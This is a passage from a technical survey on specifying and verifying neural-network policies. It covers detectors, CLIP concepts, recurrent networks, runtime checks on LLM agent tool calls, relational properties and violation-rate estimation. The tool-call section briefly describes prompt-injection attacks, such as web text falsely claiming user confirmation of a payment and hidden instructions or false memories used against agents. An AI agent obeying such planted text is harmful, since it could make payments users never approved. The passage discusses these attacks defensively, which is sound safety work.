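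Temporal logic has the same gap. Its formulas rely on a *labelling function*, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as giving the basic statements that are true in each state. In their example, an office robot must never enter the conference room while the room is busy. Checking this rule requires knowing whether the room is busy. A simulator can supply that label, but a real robot may have to work it out from camera images.

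Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing formula, including regions around recorded images, a second neural network that detects the object, and concepts from a model trained on captioned images. Most of the experiments are on image classifiers rather than policies, but writing the precondition is the same problem for both.

### Regions around recorded images

The simplest substitute starts from an image that a person has labelled. The precondition covers every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in the labelled image by at most ε, and the postcondition requires the right answer for that label. This set of images is a box, so ordinary verifiers accept it.

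*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that verified regions around the training images in MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, cover 0% of the unseen test images. For example, with brightness running from 0 to 1, one test image of the digit 1 differs from the closest of 6,000 training images by 0.5294 in at least one pixel (*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, 2024). But changing the pixels of that training image by at most 0.2 can make the network classify it as an 8. Any region large enough to contain the test image would therefore also contain a counterexample.

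Measuring distance by the largest change in any pixel doesn't match how people compare images. If someone shifts a white digit on a black background by one pixel, some pixels along its edge change from black to white. The distance is then close to its maximum of 1, although the digit looks the same.

Geng and colleagues propose using the network's neurons to describe a larger region. For each digit, they find the neurons active on at least 99% of its training images and those active on at most 1%. An image follows the digit's *activation pattern* if it activates every neuron in the first group and none in the second. They prove that every possible image that follows the pattern for 1 is classified as a 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%.

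The 84% figure is the highest among the ten digits. The corresponding patterns cover 71% of the test images of an 8, and 78% of all test images. A looser pattern for 1, which includes only neurons that behave the same way on every training image, covers 99% of the test images, but the verifier could find misclassified images that follow it. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* improves the trade-off by leaving out neurons that the proof doesn't need. For the digit 2, this reduces the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raises its coverage of test images from 81% to 99%.

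A more basic weakness of activation patterns as preconditions is that they describe how the network reacts to an image rather than what the image shows. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, 24 of the 10,000 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their label. A proof that the network outputs a digit whenever an image follows that digit's pattern would guarantee the wrong answer on those images. The designer also can't write the pattern before training, and has to find it again whenever the network changes.

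### A detector inside the specification

Xie and colleagues put a second network into the specification. If f is the driving policy and g is a network trained to detect stop signs, the requirement becomes:

- P(x): g(x) = "yes".
- Q(x, f(x)): f(x) is BRAKE.

This is still a pointwise property, because g is a fixed function and P is therefore a fixed set of images. The verifier treats f and g as one network with a shared input. Xie and colleagues did this with only small changes to an existing verifier.

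Xie and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on ten types of German traffic sign. One property required the classifier to agree with a detector whenever the detector recognised a particular digit or sign. All the traffic sign classifiers satisfied it, but for digits the tool found a counterexample in every check it completed. They believe that the traffic sign classifiers passed because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels. The networks were also tiny, with 36 hidden neurons in each traffic sign classifier and 15 in each detector, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a real camera.

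A proof about the detector's answer is weaker than a proof about pedestrians. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians and gives a false alarm on 1% of other images. For 10,000 images, 100 of which show a pedestrian, the result is:

| | Detector answers "yes" | Detector answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | 95 images: the policy certainly brakes | 5 images: the proof guarantees nothing |
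| No pedestrian | 99 images: the policy brakes needlessly | 9,801 images: no requirement |

The policy may still brake for the five missed pedestrians, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer pedestrians, but it would usually raise more false alarms, which the policy would have to brake for.

If the images are representative of real driving, the proof shows that the policy fails to brake for at most 5% of pedestrians. The proof is useful only if the detector is more reliable or more thoroughly tested than the policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply detectors, which would let many developers share the cost of testing one. They also recommend training the detector on different data from the policy and preferably giving it a different architecture. Otherwise both networks may overlook the same pedestrians,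 and the proof will still succeed.

A designer who trusts the detector could run it in the car and brake whenever it outputs "yes", as a shield would. Verifying the policy instead makes sense if the detector is too slow to run in the car, but a large detector also makes verification harder.

Another difficulty is that the detector gives an answer for every combination of pixels, including random noise, so a verifier may return a counterexample that no camera would ever record. Xie and colleagues reduce this problem with an *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its input. It reproduces familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the specification can exclude any image whose reproduction differs too much from the original. They found counterexamples that looked like real digits only when they used the autoencoder. But the autoencoder is itself a learned network, and the proof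 doesn't cover real images that the autoencoder reproduces badly.

### Concepts from captioned images

Training a separate detector for every object takes a lot of work. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, instead use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of 512 numbers, and gives an image and its caption similar lists. To define the concept "metallic", they average the lists for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in an image is the similarity between this average and the image's list.

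A designer can then write conditions such as "If the image contains the concepts *metallic* and *wheels* but not *ears*, the classifier outputs *truck* or *car*". An image contains a concept if it is more similar to that concept than to the others on a chosen list. A rule for a driving policy could use the concept *pedestrian* in the same way.

Including all of CLIP would make verification very slow. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by using the classifier's own internal representation of an image, which is also a list of 512 numbers. They fit a linear formula that converts this list into an approximation of CLIP's list. The verifier then handles only the formula and the classifier's last layer, and each check takes at most a few seconds.

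The conversion is not exact. In one example, CLIP correctly recognises an aeroplane, but the converted version of the classifier's list gives the answer "ship". Mangal and colleagues therefore describe their proofs as sound only with respect to the concept definitions. They tested the definitions on labelled images, for example by measuring how often *wheels* is stronger than *wings* in pictures of trucks. Such a test measures average accuracy, so it has the same weakness as a detector's miss rate.

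In the verification experiments, most of the properties ran in the opposite direction, such as "If the classifier answers *truck*, then *wheels* is stronger than *ears*". Verifying such a property tests whether the classifier answers for the right reasons. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. In a few regions the verifier found no violation of any property, but each of these regions contained only one point. Larger regions included many lists that probably don't correspond to any real image, and the researchers attribute many of the violations to these lists. They say that specifying exactly which inputs are realistic is an unsolved problem.

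### Policies with memory

Memory can help when the current observation leaves something out. A robot that detected the table leg two steps ago can avoid it even though the leg now stands between two beams. The basic limit then applies to whole histories, so no policy can tell two states apart if both can follow exactly the same observations and actions.

*Recurrent* networks store a summary of the past in a list of numbers, the *hidden state* h. At each step, the network uses h and the new observation o to choose an action and update h. The action therefore depends on both, and a precondition on o alone is not enough. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues define the problem for a given observation o. With Q as the wanted behaviour, the policy satisfies the specification when

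for every h in H\*: Q(o, f(h, o)),

where H\* is the set of hidden states that real histories can produce. To cover many observations, the designer would need the set of pairs (h, o) that can occur together.

A small example shows why H\* is hard to describe. Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 1. After each observation o between 0 and 1, the network updates them as follows:

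- a becomes (a + o)/2.
- b becomes (b + 1 − o)/2.

The sum a + b is always 1. Suppose the policy drives into an obstacle only if a and b are both above 0.8. This can never happen, so the policy is safe. But a verifier that calculates a separate range for each number finds only that each lies between 0 and 1. It will therefore report a = b = 0.9 as a counterexample, although no history produces those values.

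In this example, the designer can fix the problem by adding a + b = 1 to the precondition. But a trained network may have hundreds of hidden numbers, and nobody knows which relations hold between them. Listing the possible hidden states isn't practical either. If each observation in the example is 0 or 1, every history produces a different value of a, so there are 1,024 possible values after ten steps and more than a million after twenty.

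H\* also depends on the environment and the policy. An obstacle can't appear and disappear at every step, which rules out some sequences of observations. Because the policy's actions affect what it observes next, retraining can change which histories occur as well as the hidden states they produce.

Marzari and colleagues describe two earlier approaches. One replaces the hidden state with a limited number of discrete values, and the other calculates the reachable hidden states from a known model of the environment. Both may scale badly because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state or the length of the run. Even with a perfect test for whether a hidden state can occur, finding all the unsafe hidden states would be at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle.

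A designer can avoid hidden states by giving the policy a fixed number of past observations as ordinary inputs, as in Aurora, the network that controls sending rates. An input-output specification can then refer to the history directly, but the policy cannot use anything older. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also take past inputs directly, but the length of the history varies. Marzari and colleagues note that existing verification methods have difficulty with this varying length and with the operations that transformers use to combine their inputs.

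### Fields and text in tool calls

A language-model agent acts on the world through *tool calls*, structured requests to other software. A payment might take the form transfer(recipient = "Bob", amount = 100), where "transfer" is the name of the tool and the recipient and amount are fields. Consider the preference "Never pay more than 100 dollars, and never pay without the user's confirmation":

| Part of the preference | Where the information is | What a program has to do |
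|---|---|---|
| The action is a payment | name of the tool | compare two names |
| The amount is at most 100 | field of the call | compare two numbers |
| The user has confirmed this payment | conversation | interpret text |

The first two parts are conditions on the action, and a program can check them exactly. Confirmation is part of the precondition, and checking for it raises the same problem as checking for the pedestrian. "Yes" may answer a different question, and "Fine, but wait until Friday" is not permission to pay today. A web page that the agent reads may also contain the sentence "The user has confirmed the payment".

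Two systems from 2025 check proposed actions while the agent runs, instead of proving a property of the language model for every possible conversation. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, the designer writes rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. Their example concerns a user who asks the agent to send 100 dollars to Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
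enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before each transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not (the exclamation mark means "not"), it pauses and asks the user to approve the transfer. Other enforcements stop the agent, carry out a different action, or return the decision to a language model by asking it to reconsider.

The rule requires asking the user directly, which avoids interpreting the conversation, but it still depends on the definition of `is_to_family_member`. The user may have a son called Bob and a new colleague with the same name. If the recipient field contains only "Bob", the program can't tell which Bob the field refers to, whereas an account number would identify the recipient.

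Wang and colleagues tested their system on risky computer code, household robots and self-driving cars. With hand-written rules, it stopped more than 90% of the unsafe code and all the hazardous robot actions and traffic violations. The checks took only milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Of the robot actions these rules flagged, 96% were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. These results are for particular rules and sets of hazards, so they don't guarantee that the rules will catch a new kind of hazard.

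*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a formal proof. A language model turns a safety request in ordinary English into a short Python program that decides whether to allow an action, and writes the program's preconditions P and postconditions Q. The system can ask the user about ambiguities, or choose the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then tests the program and uses a verifier to try to prove the Hoare triple {P} program {Q}. If the proof fails, the language model revises its work and the system tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

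The C in this triple is the checking program, not the agent. For the payment example, such a program could be:

```
def allow_payment(amount, user_confirmed):
    return user_confirmed and amount <= 100
```

A verifier can easily prove that this program never allows a payment when user_confirmed is false. But in the experiments by Miculicich and colleagues, a language model sets the value of user_confirmed when it reads the agent's data and fills in the program's arguments. If the model mistakes "Fine, but wait until Friday" for a confirmation, the program allows the payment even though the proof is still correct.

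This is the detector problem again, with the added risk of deliberate attack. A detector's miss rate on ordinary images gives some idea of how often it will fail on the road, because most pedestrians don't try to avoid detection. But an attacker can write text specifically to make a language model report a confirmation, so a low error rate on ordinary conversations is weak evidence that the risk is low under attack.

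The proof can also succeed when the program and its conditions contain the same mistake, which can happen because language models produce both from the same request. If both define "large payments" as payments above 10,000 dollars when the user meant 100, the verifier will find no conflict. The questions to the user are meant to catch such misunderstandings before the proof.

Miculicich and colleagues evaluated the complete system, including the unproved step that fills in the arguments. In one set of tests, they attacked ten agents in areas such as finance with hidden instructions or false memories, then measured how many attacks succeeded and how many of the original tasks the agents still completed. Two other sets test whether the system enforces access rules, for example by refusing a question about intensive-care patients if the answer requires data that the user's role can't access.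 For the attack tests, they also had a language model judge the action directly from the same information, without a verified program. This helps to show whether the program improves on the language model's own judgement.

For payments, the designer can make confirmation a field as well. The payment software could show the user the recipient and amount, and store a record of both when the user presses a button. The precondition would be "No unused record matches the recipient and amount of this call", and the postcondition would forbid the payment. A program can check this exactly, as long as the agent can't create or change the records itself. Marking each record as used prevents the agent from making the same payment twice on one confirmation. The drawback is that the user has to press the button even after clearly agreeing in the conversation.

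## Preferences that compare one decision with another

Conditions on images or tool calls still apply to one input at a time, but for some preferences, whether an action is acceptable depends on what the policy does on other inputs. In the earlier example, "Keep to one side of the corridor, either side", turning left at one point is fine only if the robot also turns left at the next. A *relational property* compares the policy's actions on two or more inputs, so it can express many preferences about consistency. A verifier can check it by analysing two copies of the network together, but this takes much more computation than checking a property of single inputs.

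### Requirements on a set of runs

The general theory comes from computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by the set of all its possible runs. A *trace property* is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in that set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted systems, and therefore a set of sets of runs. "In every run, the mean response time is below one second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because a slow run is acceptable if the other runs are fast enough.

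When a run of a policy f is a single decision, it is a pair (x, f(x)), and the policy is the set of all these pairs. An input-output specification is then a trace property, and any preference that divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones is a hyperproperty.

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if at most k runs are enough to prove any violation. An input-output specification for single decisions is 1-safety, because one counterexample refutes it. Keeping to one side is 2-safety, because showing that the robot has switched sides takes both a left turn and a right turn. Their example for larger k is a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even in separate runs. The limit on mean response time isn't k-safety for any k, because enough fast runs could still bring the average within the limit, however slow the observed runs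 are.

### Four preferences and their formulas

Each of these formulas applies to all pairs of inputs x and x′:

- **Similar inputs get similar actions (robustness).** If ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d. Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, for example the largest difference in any one of them.
- **More danger never yields less braking (monotonicity).** If x′ differs from x only in that the obstacle is closer, then f(x′) ≥ f(x), where f is the strength of braking.
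- **The policy treats two people alike if they differ only in a protected attribute (individual fairness).** If x = (s, r) and x′ = (s′, r), then f(x) = f(x′), where s is the protected attribute and r is everything else.
- **The robot follows the same convention everywhere.** If the robot has to choose a side at both x and x′, then f(x) = f(x′).

In each case, two acceptable policies can combine into an unacceptable one:

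| Preference | Policy f | Policy h | Unacceptable combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | always drive at 0.2 m/s | always drive at 0.8 m/s | f within a metre of an obstacle, h beyond: the speed jumps by 0.6 |
| Monotonicity | always brake at 2 m/s² | always brake at 5 m/s² | f within 10 metres, h beyond: the car brakes less when closer |
| Fairness | approve every loan | refuse every loan | f for men, h for women |
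| Convention | always LEFT | always RIGHT | f at one point, h at the next |

None of the four preferences has an exact pointwise form, by the test for input-output specifications. An approximate form that must accept every acceptable policy is useless, because it accepts every policy. Every constant policy, including each f and h in the table, satisfies all four formulas, so the approximate form must accept it. Any other policy can be assembled from constant ones by following, at each input, the constant policy that takes the desired action, so a pointwise form must accept that policy too.

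A relational property is rarely enough on its own, because a constant policy may satisfy it. For example, a car that never brakes satisfies the monotonicity formula. The designer still needs pointwise conditions, such as the braking distances calculated earlier, to specify what the car should do.

The fairness formula also doesn't stop a policy from using a postcode that closely tracks ethnicity, because it only compares people with the same postcode. And it can compare an applicant with someone who couldn't exist. If the protected attribute is age and another input is years of work experience, the formula pairs a 58-year-old who has worked for 35 years with a 22-year-old who has done the same. The designer should exclude such pairs, because these counterexamples reveal little about how the policy treats real applicants.

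### Robustness around one input and everywhere

*Local robustness* concerns the surroundings of one chosen input c, like the regions around recorded images. If the designer also fixes the correct action a, it is an ordinary pointwise property:

- P(x): ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε.
- Q(x, f(x)): f(x) = a.

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes robustness queries for agents in this way, although its Q stands for the unwanted action.

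If the designer leaves the action a unspecified and asks only that the policy act throughout the region as it does at c, the property becomes relational. The policies "always LEFT" and "always RIGHT" both satisfy it, but a policy that mixes the two may not. For a trained network, the designer can run it once at c and use the result as a. This makes the check pointwise, but the specification then applies only to that network. If the network's action at c is wrong, a successful proof shows that the network takes the same wrong action throughout the region.

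*Global robustness* applies the same requirement around every input. For a policy that chooses between separate actions, such as LEFT and RIGHT, the strict version is:

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x′).

Unfortunately, almost no useful policy can satisfy this:

**If a policy is not constant on a connected set of inputs, then for every ε > 0 there are two inputs at most ε apart on which it takes different actions.**

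*Proof for a box.* Since the policy is not constant, there are inputs u and v with f(u) ≠ f(v). Dividing the straight line from u to v into steps no longer than ε gives a chain of inputs u = z₀, z₁, …, zₙ = v. If the policy took the same action on every pair of neighbours, it would take the same action at u and v. It doesn't, so some neighbours zᵢ and zᵢ₊₁, which are at most ε apart, get different actions.

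The proof works for any connected set, because a chain of steps no longer than ε joins any two of its points. Making ε smaller therefore doesn't help. A robot that turns towards the side with more room has to switch from LEFT to RIGHT somewhere, and there are always inputs within ε of each other on either side of the switch.

If actions are numbers and the designer allows them to differ by up to d, the same chain only limits the change in action to d per step. For d = 0.1, a robot can still go from 0.2 m/s to 0.8 m/s over six or more steps.

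### Ignoring switches where the policy is unsure

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, repair the definition by permitting a switch where the network has low confidence. They convert the scores z₁, …, zₙ into numbers that add up to 1, using the *softmax* function e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)). The network's *confidence* is the largest of these numbers. For a threshold κ, the requirement becomes:

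for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at x is above κ, then f(x) = f(x′).

Suppose x is how much more room there is on the left than on the right, in metres, and the score for LEFT exceeds the score for RIGHT by k · x. The robot turns left when x is positive. With two actions, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the lead of the winning action, so it is above 0.75 when the lead is above ln 3, or about 1.1. Let κ = 0.75 and ε = 0.01:

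- If k = 100, an input within 0.01 of the switch has a lead of at most 1 and a confidence of at most 0.73. The policy satisfies the requirement.
- If k = 200, the input x = 0.006 has a lead of 1.2 and a confidence of 0.77. The input x′ = −0.004 is only 0.01 away, but there the robot turns right. The policy violates the requirement.

But these two policies take the same action on every input and differ only in their confidence, so the repaired requirement is no longer purely about behaviour. A developer could make almost any policy pass by dividing all its scores by 1,000. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence pass trivially, and point to separate research on making confidence match accuracy. Matching the two is harder for an agent trained on rewards, because there is usually no list of correct actions to measure its accuracy against.

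Two experiments by the same researchers tested the fairness of small networks they had trained on public data. Both compared inputs that differed in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and could also differ slightly in the other numerical attributes. For a network that rates credit risk, they proved fairness with respect to gender and age at every confidence above 0.5, which took about 11 seconds per attribute. The other network was trained on data from COMPAS, a system that helps US judges predict reoffending. Changing a defendant's ethnicity could change this network's prediction even when its confidence was 0.969. The researchers could prove fairness only for predictions made with confidence above 0.999, and the proof took almost three hours.

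The range between 0.969 and 0.999 remains undecided because the tool must approximate softmax. For n possible answers, the error can reach (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², plus a small term. The fraction is zero for two answers, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To certify a network with five possible answers at a confidence of 0.9, the tool has to prove the property for confidences from about 0.57 upwards. With ten answers the error would be 0.5, and the tool would have to work at confidences below 0.5, where the soundness proof no longer applies. The method is therefore limited to networks with two to five outputs.

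Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) found the 2024 definition too strict for some networks that seem secure. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, they therefore require equal answers only if the confidence is above κ at *both* inputs. The robot with k = 200 passes this version because its confidence at x′ = −0.004 is only 0.69, and any two inputs on opposite sides of the switch with confidence above κ are more than 0.01 apart. This weaker requirement makes sense if something safe happens whenever confidence is low, such as a person taking over. Without such a fallback, a tiny change in the input can still turn a high-confidence left turn into a low-confidence right turn.

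### Checking two copies as one network

A verifier that handles only pointwise properties can still check a relational one through *self-composition*. The designer places two copies of the network side by side, with the same weights but separate inputs, and treats them as one network:

F(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′)).

The relation between the two decisions then becomes an ordinary pair of conditions on the doubled input. Suppose a car's policy receives the distance D to an obstacle and the speed v, and outputs a braking strength b. A prime marks the second copy. "More danger never yields less braking" becomes:

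- P: D′ ≤ D and v′ = v.
- Q: b′ ≥ b.

Both conditions are linear, so an ordinary verifier can handle them. A counterexample is a pair of situations in which the car brakes less when it is closer. The limit on input-output specifications still holds, because it concerns conditions on a single input of f. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works for every k-safety property with k copies of f.

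The second copy doubles the number of neurons, so the worst case for one of the aircraft networks grows from 2³⁰⁰ combinations to 2⁶⁰⁰. A global property also must hold across the whole permitted input range, whereas local robustness covers only a small region around one input.

Separate output ranges also lose the connection between the two copies, as they did between two scores. If f(x) = 5x, with x between 0 and 1 and x′ at most 0.01 away from x, the outputs differ by at most 0.05, but their separate ranges would allow a difference of 5.

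The 2026 method of Athavale and colleagues avoids this by tracking the difference between the copies through the network, as well as the values in each copy. In a layer that computes weighted sums, constant terms cancel, so only the weights affect the difference. In the example, the difference becomes 5 · 0.01 = 0.05. A max(0, ·) neuron never makes a difference larger. They report that the previous approach could handle at most 15 such neurons, while theirs handles a network with 500 and another with six layers of 50. Tools for local robustness handle thousands.

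### Agents that manage video, radio and internet traffic

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) applies self-composition to three agents trained by reinforcement learning. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, CMARS divides radio capacity between groups of mobile users, and Aurora, which appeared earlier, controls how fast a computer sends data. The properties are "symbolic" because both inputs can vary over ranges, whereas local robustness fixes one of them.

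These preferences compare the agent's action at an input x with its action at x + s, where s is a change of up to 0.01. Robustness preferences allow all inputs to change in either direction, while monotonicity preferences change only selected inputs, in one direction. For example, a monotonicity preference can state that Pensieve should not choose a much lower video quality when the measured network speed rises.

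This comparison is hard to verify because the action each copy will choose isn't known in advance. Zangooei and colleagues therefore split the property into one query for each forbidden pair of actions. Pensieve has six quality levels, and a fall of three or more counts as a violation, which gives six forbidden pairs: from level 4 to 1, from 5 to 1 or 2, and from 6 to 1, 2 or 3. Each query tests whether some x and s make the first action score highest in one copy and the second score highest in the other. The property holds exactly when no such x and s exist for any pair, so the split introduces no approximation.

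| Agent | Actions | Smallest forbidden change | Monotonicity queries | Robustness queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 6 quality levels | 3 levels | 6 | 12 |
| CMARS, smaller version | 15 allocations | 8 units | 28 | 56 |
| CMARS, larger version | 30 allocations | 16 units | 105 | 210 |
| Aurora | a number | reversal of direction | 1 | 2 |

(The paper's text forbids only changes *larger* than 3, 8 and 16, but its numbers of queries fit the table.)

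In the most striking counterexample, from the larger version of CMARS, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 in a lightly loaded network raised the allocation from 3 units to 29. The researchers warn that measurement noise could set off such a jump and that an attacker could exploit this sensitivity.

Two networks for Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters, earned almost the same reward, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer queries undecided within the time limit of ten minutes per query. Some queries that held for an earlier version of a network failed for a later one that had been trained further, so a proof about one version can't be carried over to the next.

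The tolerance of three levels makes the property much weaker than strict monotonicity. A policy could choose the highest quality on the slowest connection and drop one level each time the speed rises by a fifth of its range. This is the opposite of what the designer wants, but the policy passes because it never drops by three levels when the speed changes by only 0.01. It also passes the robustness check. Forbidding every drop would exclude this policy, but would take 15 queries instead of six. Zangooei and colleagues include a tolerance so that small, harmless fluctuations don't count as violations, but a designer who uses one should also compare inputs that are far apart.

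Aurora outputs a number instead of choosing from a set of actions. The number is the mean of a random adjustment to the sending rate, and a violation is a small change in the inputs that moves this mean from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, or the reverse. All three verifiers proved Aurora's robustness and two monotonicity properties when each input was limited to the middle 70% of its range. Because Aurora has nine inputs, these proofs cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the possible input combinations. On the full ranges, one verifier found violations of all three properties and the other two ran out of time.

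## Frequencies, priorities and strengths of preference

A specification gives each policy a pass or a fail, whether it concerns one decision or compares several. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, describes preferences in more detail by ranking options from best to worst. It often also gives each option a *utility*, a number that shows how much better one option is than another. A designer needs this detail when every available policy fails the specification or when two requirements conflict.

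### Grades from nested specifications

A designer can recover part of the ranking by writing several specifications of increasing strictness. For example, they could forbid a robot from driving forward when an obstacle is within 0.1 metres, within 0.2 metres or within 0.3 metres. A policy that satisfies the strictest version also satisfies the other two, so policies fall into four grades, including those that fail all three.

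By the assembly test, a ranking with finitely many grades can be written as nested input-output specifications if, for every grade, any policy assembled from policies of at least that grade also reaches it. "The fewer mistakes, the better" fails this test. If one policy makes a mistake only on input A and another only on input B, a policy assembled from them can make both mistakes. Nested specifications also can't show whether a higher grade is worth a longer route, because they rank the grades but don't measure how much better one is than another.

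### Measuring how much of a region fails

To compare policies that all fail, Corsi and colleagues calculate the *violation rate*:

violation rate = volume of the inputs in P whose action breaks Q / volume of P.

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) compute the share of inputs in a region that break Q. They use a verifier to check whether any input in the region breaks Q and whether any satisfies it. If none breaks Q, the share is 0%, and if none satisfies Q, it is 100%. If the region contains both kinds of input, they split it in half and repeat both checks on each half.

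The two scores y₀ = 2x and y₁ = x + 0.05 from the earlier splitting example show how this works. The policy breaks the requirement y₀ < y₁ from x = 0.05 upwards, so on the region from 0 to 0.07 the true rate is 0.02/0.07, or about 28.6%. Each split narrows the range:

| Splits | Entirely violating | Still mixed | Possible violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% to 50% |
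| 3 | 25% | 12.5% | 25% to 37.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.25% | 25% to 31.25% |

With more inputs, the boundary between good and bad behaviour runs through many more pieces. Marzari and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle. The network that encodes such a puzzle shows why. Each solution corresponds to exactly one counterexample, so a tool that counts the counterexamples also counts the solutions. (These counterexamples are single points without any volume, so the result concerns inputs rounded to a fixed number of digits.)

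In their experiments on networks with two layers of 32 neurons, an exact count took between three and four hours with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours with five.

### Estimating the rate

Marzari and colleagues therefore built CountingProVe, a randomised method. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the input region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count, then scales that count up to estimate the total. Every violating input has an even chance of surviving each cut, so the estimate is right on average even if the cuts divide the violations unevenly.

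A single estimate can still be far too high. CountingProVe therefore makes 350 estimates, lowers each by about 1.4%, and reports the smallest. Each lowered estimate has up to a 98.6% chance of being too high, but the chance that all 350 are too high is below 1%, so the smallest is a reliable lower bound. Running the same procedure on the inputs that satisfy Q gives an upper bound.

The researchers applied this to five of the aircraft networks that violate property 2, which forbids giving "clear of conflict" the worst score when a slow intruder is far away. After about four hours per network, the lower bounds were between 0.45% and 2.35% and the upper bounds between 3.43% and 5.22%, so the networks break the property in only a small part of the region. But all five ranges include 3%, so they don't show which network is best, although choosing between models was one of the uses Marzari and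 colleagues had proposed.

Newer methods are much faster. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares three that map the violating region approximately. Each cell gives the share of that region that the method found and the time it took:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft) | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
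| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin (formation flying) | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

An exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS alone. PREMAP's approximation error is zero, while the other two, which rely on sampling, have errors of 0.02% to 0.5%. All three miss between a tenth and a quarter of the violating region, so a violation rate calculated from their maps would be too low by roughly that proportion.

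### Volume is not frequency

Corsi and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Their evidence comes from CartPole, where the policy rarely met the inputs that led to violations during 10,000 runs. This pattern is plausible for a trained policy, because training offers more chances to correct mistakes on common inputs, but it doesn't hold in general.

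Suppose a robot follows a wall on its right, and on 40% of its decisions the right-hand sensor reads between 0.20 and 0.21 metres. If the precondition allows any reading from 0 to 1 metre, this band makes up 1% of its volume. A policy that breaks Q only inside the band has a violation rate of 1% but fails on 40% of its decisions. In general,

share of decisions that fail = violation rate × concentration,

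where the concentration is how many times more often the policy meets the violating inputs than it would if it met all inputs in P equally often. Here it is 40. The violation rate is an upper bound only if the concentration is at most 1, and a verifier that has only the network can't check this. The policy's own actions influence the concentration too, since they determine where the robot goes.

The violation rate also depends on how the input is encoded. Suppose a policy breaks Q whenever an obstacle is less than 2 metres away, and P covers distances from 1 to 10 metres. The rate is 1/9, or 11%. If the network instead receives 1 divided by the distance, P runs from 0.1 to 1 and the violations from 0.5 to 1, so the same behaviour has a rate of 56%.

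Even when an upper bound on the failure rate per decision is correct, a policy can still fail at least once in most long runs. If it fails on 0.1% of its decisions, independently of each other, it will fail at least once in 63% of runs of 1,000 decisions.

The violation rate can still be a useful warning. Corsi and colleagues compared six aircraft networks that earned the same reward but had violation rates from about 50% down to 5% on two simple properties, such as "If an intruder is close on the left, never turn left". The estimated collision rate fell with the violation rate every time, from 14.2% to 0.7%. They estimated collisions by comparing the networks' advice with the correct actions in a set of dangerous situations, not by simulating flights. When they trained their robots, the violation rate was low at first because the robots hardly moved, and it later rose again as the robots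 learned shorter and riskier routes.

### Training near past violations

ε-retrain, the method from the paper that introduced the phrase "behavioral preference", tries to reduce violations by making the agent practise where it went wrong. Marzari and colleagues add these steps to ordinary training:

1. When the agent violates the preference, take its input from one step earlier.
2. Draw a small box of fixed width around this input. For a robot that has just hit something ahead, the box might cover front readings up to 0.05 and neighbouring readings from 0.03 to 0.08.
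3. If all the bounds of this box are within 0.03 of those of an earlier box, merge the two into the smallest box that contains both.
4. Start the next run inside one of the boxes with probability ε, and anywhere in the state space otherwise. In the experiments, ε falls from 1 to 0.5 over the first three quarters of training.

This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and it assumes that inputs close to a violation are dangerous too. Marzari and colleagues did not trust this assumption for a power grid, so they stored the exact input instead of a box around it.

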